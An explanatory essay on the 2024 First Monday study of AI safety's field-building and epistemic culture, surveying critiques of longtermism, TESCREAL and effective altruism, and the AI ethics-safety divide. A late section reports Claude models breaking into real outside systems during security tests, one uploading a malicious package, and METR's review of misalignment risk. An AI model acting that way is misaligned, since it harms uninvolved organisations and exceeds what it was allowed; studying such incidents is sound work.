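# Mona Wang and co-authors' study of AI safety among social-science critiques of the field

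## What the study examined and what it found

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety," by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, appeared in April 2024 in First Monday, an online journal about the internet and society. The article describes how several overlapping communities, worried about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do to humanity, built a research field with its own funders, forums, career paths and competitions.

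In the study, AI safety means the field that grew up around preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophic or existential harm. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing its long-term potential. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but an effective altruist can care only about present-day problems such as malaria. The rationalist community, which formed around the web forum LessWrong and related blogs, aims to reason better, and much of its writing concerns the risks of AI.

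"Safety" in a wider sense also includes research usually called AI ethics, which the study does not cover. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed points out that researchers were studying biased hiring software and wrongful arrests from faulty face recognition for years before a community took the name AI safety for itself.

All five authors had ties to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The first author, Shazeda Ahmed, earned a doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information and had earlier studied China's social credit system. A seminar notice from the Princeton center lists the other four as Ahmed's colleagues there. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed traces the interest in AI safety to the work on China. Ahmed says talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China was becoming talk of a race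 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would outperform humans at most tasks.

Wang, the last author listed, is a computer scientist who mainly studies network security and surveillance. According to a speaker profile from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hacker association, Wang's Princeton dissertation was on preventing mass surveillance through stronger network security, and Wang will join the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in 2027. The Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, hosts Wang's analyses of the encryption in WeChat and of security flaws in the social media app RedNote. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the First Monday article alongside papers on getting around censorship and keeping internet traffic private. Only one other paper listed there is similar, a 2022 study by Wang, Jaźwińska and others of how labour organisers in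 the American technology industry protect their privacy. Nearly all the public information about why the team did the AI safety study, and what it might mean, comes from Ahmed, so the opinions that follow from essays and interviews are Ahmed's.

### A group and its practices

Wang and co-authors asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain what they call the "AI safety epistemic community". An epistemic community is a group of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge, and the authors argue that the circles around EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one.

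The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina used her term "epistemic culture" to compare how physicists and molecular biologists establish what they know. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, an essay for the group blog Crooked Timber, defines it as the cultural practices by which people constitute and spread knowledge. It matters for the study's argument that a person can take part in these practices without belonging to the community. A computer science professor who accepts a grant from an EA funder, enters a competition or posts a paper on a forum is taking part, whatever the professor believes about the far future.

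"Field-building", by contrast, is a term from within AI safety, where people use it to mean deliberately growing their field. Ahmed applies it to the movement of people, money and research, and to community building and career advice.

The work began in spring 2022, after Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed large sums to EA and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. For years, Ahmed had noticed people with these interests at AI events, where they formed a tight group outside the mainstream. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the new money looked likely to give the group a boost. Starting from the Fund's grants, the team identified the research, fellowships, community work and new institutions being funded in the field, and described the overall picture. The team also read the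 founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and EA.

FTX went bankrupt before the end of the year and the Fund dissolved. Ahmed recalls asking the co-authors early on why the study would matter if the community had vanished by 2023. They answered that it would still help explain how AI hype cycles work and what beliefs they can lead people to accept. The community had grown by the time the article came out.

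Tracing funding suits a study of how a field grows because it shows what funders wanted to exist, which an author's stated beliefs may not. It also skews the sample. The Future Fund was an EA institution, so anyone who starts with its grants will find people with EA ideas. Starting with government grants for the safety of industrial robots would have led to different people. The method therefore gives stronger support to the claim that this community built a field than to the claim that AI safety as a whole rests on this community's ideas. Ahmed does have some testimony for the second claim. Early in the research, Ahmed heard a talk by Sam Bowman, a New York University computer scientist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, who said that people from the EA, x-risk and longtermist communities made up the majority of those advocating for AI safety. The team made this insider's estimate, from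 around 2022, central to its research.

The 2024 First Monday article is easy to confuse with a second project by the same group, a set of interviews about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The Science & Justice Research Center's talk announcement, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), still described the interview findings as preliminary. In October of that year, TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025) listed the project as in progress under the title "The Work of 'Aligning' Artificial Intelligence". In a related study by a different team, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 research papers and found that most of them never define human values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. Ahmed's remarks in an interview that most alignment researchers are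 earnest and that some reject longtermism draw on conversations that were not part of the 2024 article.

### Four places where the field makes recruits and knowledge

The article begins with an imagined computer science student at an American research university who is interested in the ethical consequences of the technology. To meet like-minded people, the student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence, and finds web forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. Talk there of doing the most good leads the student to decide to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job at a technology company building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and spends free hours reading forum papers on how to make such models safer. The student then realises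 that the community behind these choices is also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI. The authors say that this story approximates a path that real people follow.

Students enter AI safety largely through web forums and career advice. Ahmed names LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the newer Alignment Forum. (Ahmed calls LessWrong an EA forum, which some of its rationalist users would dispute.) The career advice comes mainly from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a large job board sorted by cause. It ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and for years AI safety scored well on neglectedness. On Overthink, Ahmed says that the field now has too much money for that argument to hold, and that the recommended employers now include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The recruits the team noticed came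 mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They tended to have read *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

Members produce much of the field's knowledge on the same forums. They post research there without peer review, and others build on it within days because they think the matter urgent. People sympathetic to the field also see a drawback in this. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and so left behind academia's problems and, perhaps, some of its strengths.

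Forecasting creates a sense of urgency. Organisations sometimes hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a given score on a benchmark, and to defend the prediction. If the model gets there early, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and so as a reason to spend more on safety research. Ahmed is evidently suspicious of this reasoning. Progress that outpaces a forecast is evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but the case for more spending also depends on how fast safety work is moving and whether money would speed it up, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. For someone in the student's position, a forecast turns a worry about the distant future into a reason to choose a career now.

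Ahmed divides the research into four strands. The first is monitoring models for unplanned capabilities that emerge as the models grow. The second is alignment. The third, robustness, aims to protect systems against improbable but hugely destructive events, such as a crash of automated trading systems. The fourth, "systemic safety", includes cybersecurity, privacy and even algorithmic bias. The field's own list of topics therefore covers more present harms than its reputation suggests, although Ahmed calls this last strand a catch-all. Research also draws students into the community by giving them work and a salary. This work takes place in companies, university groups and nonprofits, which spreads the community's members across the places where people argue about AI policy.

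Prize competitions reach people whom the forums miss. Entrants submit code or papers in answer to a technical challenge, and the winners share prize pools of up to $1 million. Whoever sets the challenge decides which problems count as safety problems. A doctoral student can enter for the money or the puzzle without having read Bostrom. Ahmed and co-authors noticed that these contests were increasingly held at established computer science conferences, as part of an effort to bring AI safety into the academic mainstream.

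Wang and co-authors argue that these practices reinforce one another, and a Future Fund contest shows how closely funding, forums, forecasting and prizes can be linked. In 2022 the Fund offered prizes on the Effective Altruism Forum of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of accomplished forecasters would find informative. After the bankruptcy, Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Fund, added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The contest also complicates critics' charge that the community is insular, since the Fund was offering strangers large sums for information it lacked.

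### Newcomers, and the worry about monoculture

By late 2023 a growing number of people were entering AI safety with no attachment to EA, longtermism or the study of x-risk. Ahmed argues that the study still applies to them because they have to pass through institutions that the epistemic culture has shaped. A young engineer who wants to make language models safe will probably look at a job board that ranks problems by EA criteria, apply for a fellowship funded by an EA donor, and read work that first appeared on a rationalist forum, and can do all this without adopting any EA beliefs.

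Ahmed said that acquaintances from the San Francisco Bay Area, who were in China in 2019 during Ahmed's fieldwork there, wore clothing with effective altruism (EA) logos but explained that they just liked the community and did not really identify as effective altruists. Ahmed also said that the Future Fund paid to release some computer science professors from a semester's teaching, and that they regarded the money as a grant like any other and did not ask what project lay behind it. The team had also seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's connection to EA, Ahmed told Hendrix. Ahmed argued that industries such as tobacco have to disclose their funding of research, and that similar disclosure here would show how some voices crowd out others.

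These examples show that people and money cross the boundary, but they are much weaker evidence that crossing it changes anyone's mind. The professor who takes the money and carries on as before is, if anything, evidence against that. A commenter on Ahmed's essay expected newcomers to influence the community instead. As AI risk came to look imminent, computer security specialists and others would join, outnumber the existing members and change the community's character. Deciding between the two accounts would require following newcomers over several years and comparing their work with that of similar people elsewhere.

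Ahmed's larger worry in the essay is that the ideas behind AI safety could become an *epistemic* monoculture and crowd out other points of view. The term adapts a phrase from computer science, "algorithmic monoculture", which Rishi Bommasani and others have used to describe many businesses depending on the same few AI models and so sharing their faults. Ahmed asks whether accepting one part of AI safety's framing would lock people into the rest, including its utilitarian habit of ranking problems by expected value. One example is a proposal, from a group of Chinese and American organisations and individuals, that companies spend up to 30% of their research budgets on AI safety. Ahmed suggests that if they did, known problems such as discriminatory hiring tools might no longer seem urgent.

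The 2023 essay's title had a question mark after "Epistemic Monoculture", but by May 2025 the title of Ahmed's talk at the Science & Justice Research Center referred to "the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture". The evidence from the intervening period is mixed. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that roughly a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from the safety field, and that philanthropists with ties to the field pay for journalists' fellowships in major newsrooms. A fifth is a large share for a community that was small in 2022, though it means that about four fifths of the people listed come from outside the field. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared and shares Ahmed's misgivings, said in the conversation with Hendrix that most work in AI is practical and grounded but lacks the other side's money,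 attention and coherence. On that description, one set of ideas has far more than its share of influence, which is a serious complaint but falls short of monoculture.

### The special issue and its reviewers

The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of *First Monday* that Metcalf edited with Jenna Burrell. Both had ties to the research institute Data & Society. The issue had seven contributions, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's paper on the ideologies they call TESCREAL, Burrell's paper on automated decisions as a form of domination, and a paper by Metcalf and others on whether public participation in AI can work at scale.

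Burrell, who edited the special issue with Metcalf, told Hendrix that she knew of a number of papers about power in AI that were "not really finding a home", including one of her own that a conference had turned down. She asked around for others and found a journal willing to take them together. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf, who described the process as unusual and deliberately supportive, said the editors asked authors for the reviews they had received elsewhere and looked for common themes. He said many of those reviewers had objected to naming power, or had found the papers too negative about the research community or too ready to generalise about people. He thought these objections unfair to work that rested on historical and sociological evidence. In *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"*, Burrell and Metcalf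 (2024) drew the broad conclusion that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications.

The editors may be right. Computer science conferences take a good deal of industry money, and reviewers seldom like being told that their own field is captured. But the earlier reviews are not public, and a careful reviewer would also object to a paper that generalised too freely about people. It is fair to ask whether any study that groups effective altruists, rationalists, forecasters and machine learning engineers into one community does this. Neither editor said that Ahmed and co-authors' paper had been rejected before, so the issue's history may not apply to this article.

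The review process affects how much weight readers can give the article. Contributors to an issue on the consolidation of power in AI would probably question one another's clarity and sources, but they were less likely to question premises they shared. An effective altruist or an alignment researcher among the reviewers might have asked for evidence that the communities had merged, or that their ideas steer newcomers who do not hold them. Ahmed makes a similar criticism of AI safety, faulting it for circulating research among like-minded people. The reviewers' shared premises matter little for the descriptive parts of the study, because sceptics can check grants, job boards, forum posts and prize announcements, which are largely public. Readers must take more on trust when the study claims that there is a single community with a hold over the people who pass through it, and the journal's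 approval supports those claims less than peer review ordinarily would.

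## Critiques of longtermism and of the movement's ideas

Critics of longtermism and AI safety often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the argument for putting existential risk ahead of other causes fails. The second is that the ideas have discredited origins, or that the movement's leaders have hidden their real aims from the public. The third, which Ahmed and co-authors make, is that a community's practices shape, and may distort, what its members believe. The abstract of their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes a culture among the community's members that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a historical link to eugenics wouldn't show that the calculations about extinction are wrong, or the reverse.

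### Thorstad's model of existential risk

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts nearly all of longtermists' ethics but questions the "astronomical value thesis", which holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. People who believe this usually also believe that the risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that the two beliefs are in tension, even though they seem to support each other.

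The argument starts from a simple model that Thorstad credits to Ord. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity runs the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If v = 1, the future is worth 4 centuries when r = 0.2 and 49 when r = 0.02.

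If somebody halves the risk for this century only, the fraction removed, f, is 0.5. Where r was 0.2, this century's risk falls to 0.1 and the value of the future rises from 4 to 4.5. Where r was 0.02, this century's risk falls to 0.01 and the value rises from 49 to 49.5. The gain is 0.5 in both cases, and in general it is f times v, whatever r is.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to humanity's chance of getting through the century, but getting through is worth only five centuries, counting this one, because the danger starts again in the next. At 2%, halving it adds one percentage point, and getting through is worth fifty centuries. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only one century's worth of value, which is enormous by ordinary standards but not astronomical. Thorstad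 points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would then be worth a trillionth of a century, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

Some obvious fixes don't help much. If people measure the cut in risk in percentage points, pessimism lowers its value, since taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a tenth as much as taking one point off a 2% risk. If later centuries are better than this one, the cut is worth more, but only slightly more for a pessimist. Even if the value of a century rises with the square of its distance from now, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century.

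The best reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control that power. If the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny, saving this century may also save a very long future. The table applies Thorstad's formula to the same example, halving a 20% risk this century, with values in centuries.

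| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 10 centuries | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Thorstad's own table uses a 10% cut, so its figures are a fifth of these. One sentence in the draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century period and a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the table both give 16.)

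The reply works if the danger passes quickly and almost completely. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity's chance of reaching safety is about 1 in 70,000, and the gain falls back to what it was under constant risk.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass in this way. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as unity and patience. Thorstad answers that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would make extinction at most twenty times more important to their governments, far less than the argument needs. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic version of the argument, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and assumes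 that societies will spend optimally.

Thorstad sets aside in a footnote a further argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission for anyone judging AI safety, because AI safety researchers are the most likely to make that argument.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from an effective altruist, argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero. If someone gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 99% chance to constant risk, halving this century's risk is worth about 8.5 centuries, seventeen times the original answer. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a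 very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

These replies are fair, but the conclusion still depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. If the 1% becomes 0.001%, the gain falls back to about half a century. Thorstad has shown that a high risk is not enough to make existential risk the world's overriding priority, and that longtermists also need a hopeful and fairly specific forecast about later centuries. The fear that AI will kill people now alive does not depend on such a forecast, and the model does little to weaken that concern.

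### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, criticise the movement's ideas by tracing their history. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. Extropianism, which dates from around 1990, was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect AI to bring a sudden break in history, and cosmists hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through space.

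Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and take their values from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they say that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes their evidence as leading figures' own writings, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics. Torres gives examples in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom and LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky both belonged to the early Extropian movement. Jaan Tallinn,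 an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk. Torres also cites a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom has since apologised, but Torres does not consider the apology full enough.

The people and funders do overlap, but it is harder to establish that the ideologies caused today's interest in AGI. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. Yet computer scientists have wanted machines with general human abilities since the 1950s, well before most of the bundle existed. The ideologies may have determined who started DeepMind and when, but that is a much smaller effect than determining whether anyone would try to build AGI.

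The Truthdig essay also defines "TESCREAList" inconsistently, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone with a link to more than one of the seven ideologies. Under the looser definition, an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and worries about future generations would qualify without wanting to live forever or leave the planet.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites, but they call TESCREAL a conspiracy framework and argue that each philosophy it names has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They repeated the objection on the political podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times* (2025). "Conspiracy"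 seems too strong for a thesis built largely on published writings and known investments. The point about progressive wings is better, since shared intellectual ancestry is weak evidence about people whose politics have since gone in opposite directions.

Brennan concedes more in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine from within effective altruism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will be among the most important technologies in history and that minds descended from ours could spread among the stars. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for showing outsiders these common premises, but that it is a mistake to infer from the premises of a conversation what everyone taking part believes. Brennan adds that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who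 thinks AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, and philosophy has little to do with that.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which deserves an answer on engineering grounds because it doesn't depend on Huxley or the history of eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety.

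### Public and core effective altruism

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, accuses the movement of telling different audiences different things. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she distinguishes public-facing EA, which is about giving to the global poor, from core EA, which is about existential risk, AI and the far future. Both use the same words, but in different senses. In public-facing EA, "impartiality" means that a child's distance from the donor doesn't matter, while in core EA it chiefly means that people who may live in a million years count as much as people alive now.

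Gleiberman observed the movement online for four years without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts, including 849 from the Effective Altruism Forum, along with archived web pages and funding records. The strongest part of the case is the chronology, which suggests that longtermism was present from the start, although many journalists have described it as a late turn in a movement about poverty. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when the idea arose for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Beckstead was writing a dissertation on the far future while appearing in the press as a donor to poor people abroad. Jonas Vollmer, who had helped to run a fundraising organisation, said in 2018 that it put long-term causes first, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

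In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), Gleiberman goes further and calls EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Part of the evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes, who later objected to the TESCREAL acronym, urged fellow transhumanists to drop their libertarian image, stress the safety of new technologies and accept a role for government. The document shows that transhumanism had a wing that cared about equality, as Hughes says, but also that at least one leading transhumanist saw talk of safety as a way to win support.

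Effective altruists who discussed the first paper online had a simpler explanation for the double meanings. "Do the most good with limited resources" is so broad that it leads people to malaria nets if they assume nobody can influence the far future, and to AI safety if they assume somebody can. This explains how honest people could use the same slogan for both, but not Vollmer's remark, which is about what donors will pay for.

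Gleiberman has "no doubt" that members sincerely believe they are doing good, which fits poorly with the Trojan horse. The evidence fits poorly too, because it consists almost entirely of things that effective altruists posted in public under their own names. In 2012 William MacAskill, another founder, wrote openly that newcomers often arrive caring about poverty or animals and are then persuaded about existential risk. The remaining complaint is about candour, since a donor who gave to fight poverty, or a student who joined for that reason, could fairly say that the movement should have been plainer about its leaders' interests.

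### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from close by

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working on existential risk when they released *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They agreed with parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism, and wanted the field to do better work. They criticised its most influential framework, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". They argued that it uses vague definitions, neglects what other disciplines have learned about assessing risk, and mixes the question of how humanity might die out with a particular, unrepresentative view of what its future should be. They wanted researchers to separate those questions and to give the public a say in decisions about risks that everyone bears.

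This is criticism of method, and it is closer to the First Monday study than criticism of the movement's ancestry is. Bad definitions and a narrow range of values can lead careful, sincere people to unreliable conclusions. Cremer's account of the paper's review before publication is closer still. The paper went through 28 versions and about twenty reviewers, roughly half of whom the authors had chosen because they would be sceptical. Some reviewers improved the paper, but others, including senior scholars, tried to stop it, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly they identified with EA, and that ideas closer to the field's orthodoxy had been accepted with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them.

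Cremer also said that the authors did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. MacAskill replied that he was sorry for what they had gone through and offered to help fund critical work. His offer is evidence against the idea that the movement's leaders punish dissent. But it also left critics seeking money from the same small circle, which was part of what Cremer wanted to change.

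### Whether the origin of a belief matters

An old objection to this kind of criticism is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. In Thorstad's paper, for example, the simple model came from Ord, a founder of effective altruism and a colleague of Bostrom's, but its origin doesn't change how much it weakens the astronomical value thesis. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics and traces their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century theology. That origin doesn't count against Gebru and Torres, just as a eugenicist origin doesn't refute transhumanism. The objection doesn't apply to their claim that discriminatory attitudes persist today, but that claim needs evidence about people today.

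Social facts matter when an outsider has to take a claim on trust. Nobody can check Ord's estimate of one in six the way anyone with some algebra can check Thorstad's formula. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, but people who think extinction very unlikely presumably have less reason to attend such a conference.

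Agreement among experts is evidence for their view only to the extent that they would be more likely to agree if they were right than if they were wrong. If a funder supports only researchers who already think the risk is high, those researchers will agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is no evidence for or against their view. An outsider should go back to whatever seemed likely before hearing from them and look for evidence that selection could not have produced, such as an experiment that a sceptic can repeat.

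The lack of outside review matters for a similar reason. A reviewer with no stake in a conclusion may notice an error that friends would miss, and if objecting is risky, some objections will never be published. Ahmed and co-authors describe forums, grants and career paths that could select for belief in this way. That gives outsiders a reason to give the community's consensus less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

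### Whether the risks are speculative

In May 2024, Ahmed warned policymakers, in a conversation with Hendrix, against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and against people who want to discuss "speculative risks". Ahmed gave the example of biological weapons, saying that instructions for making them have been on the internet since its early days and that an attacker also needs physical means. Meanwhile, Ahmed said, policymakers were putting off problems that already had proposed solutions governments could test.

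The evidence then available gave this some support. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, reported that in preliminary tests by the Alignment Research Center the model was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with a language model and those made with the internet alone. Estimates of the chance of extinction were still expert guesses. But "speculative" can mean that something hasn't happened or that nobody can test for it, and these two studies were tests, with reassuring results for the models of the time.

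In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which described four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

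In October the evaluation group METR, which grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities, but it thought Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

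In the break-ins, misaligned behaviour by advanced AI affected organisations outside the laboratory that had not agreed to take part, so it is no longer reasonable to call such behaviour merely speculative. METR's reasoning also weakens the charge that the urgency is manufactured, because reassurance based on AI's limited abilities holds only while those abilities remain limited. The incidents also lend some support to Gebru and Torres's argument about testing, because the tests themselves caused the harm.

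None of the four incidents came close to causing extinction, and METR, which has roots in AI safety and might have been expected to warn of danger, agreed that the current risk of catastrophe was probably low. No break-in can show whether Ord's estimate of one in six is closer to the truth than one in a thousand, or whether humanity will be safe in three centuries. Ahmed's complaint about priorities also still applies. A legislature that spends a session on runaway AI agents has less time for biased hiring software, and people who agree about all these incidents can still disagree about how it should divide its time.

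## The divide between AI ethics and AI safety

One of the main disputes between AI safety and AI ethics, the research and advocacy on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation, is also about how legislators should divide their time. The two communities tend to explain the same failure differently. If hiring software keeps rejecting qualified women, a safety researcher would probably say the developers gave it the wrong objective, and look for a better way to specify or check one. An ethics researcher would probably say the software has learned from a history of unfair hiring, and ask who chose the objective, whether applicants can appeal, and whether the employer should use such software at all. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes this as the difference between treating alignment as a problem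 of control and as a problem of justice.

Critics of AI safety say it diverts money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) similarly argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating AI's present harms. Engineers on the other side complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system.

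### What counts as AI safety

Researchers disagree about what the term "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. On that definition, research on biased hiring software is safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but work to a narrower one in practice. These researchers often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, and reserve "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering.

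Whether work is labeled AI ethics or AI safety affects who works with whom, what researchers read and whom governments invite as experts. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, give the example of AI companies' published safety frameworks, which commit a company to act when a model crosses a threshold for risks such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination in some form. A company could therefore comply fully with its framework and still sell a model that disadvantages Black job applicants.

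Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition would lead people to judge each project by the harm it prevents. But the definition determines only what belongs to the field, and most of the dispute is about priorities. A funder who accepts the definition and believes Ord's one-in-six estimate could still spend nearly everything on preventing extinction. Silva and Oduro see a different danger, that safety researchers might absorb research on race while keeping their existing terms.

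*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* mostly leaves this divide aside. In the introduction, Ahmed and co-authors note that people often present the safety community as directly opposed to AI ethics, but say they will not explore parallel communities in depth because they want to describe the safety community richly. Speaking personally on Overthink, Ahmed said that the opposition "has never made sense to me". Many people who study the social, labour and political issues around AI, including Ahmed, do not call their work AI ethics. This makes the divide hard to measure, because anyone measuring it must first assign people or papers to one side or the other.

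### Three attempts to measure the divide

Three recent studies sorted papers in different ways. Roytburg and Miller used the papers' vocabulary, and Silva and Oduro had a language model read titles and abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, relied mainly on where the papers came from.

| Study | Papers examined | What counted as safety | What counted as ethics |
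|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Matches with a list of 114 keywords, after a language model removed irrelevant papers | Matches with a list of 102 keywords, after the same filter |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555, up to July 2025 | An existing collection of safety papers, plus work from 35 laboratories and researchers | Everything from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 |
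| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Work on highly capable systems, including misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk | Work on harms that AI causes to people and groups |

Roytburg and Miller's main figure is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same camp. This measures homophily, people's tendency to connect with others of their own kind. An author belongs to a camp if all the keyword matches in their papers come from one list. The network has 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, and about half of them had matches on both lists.

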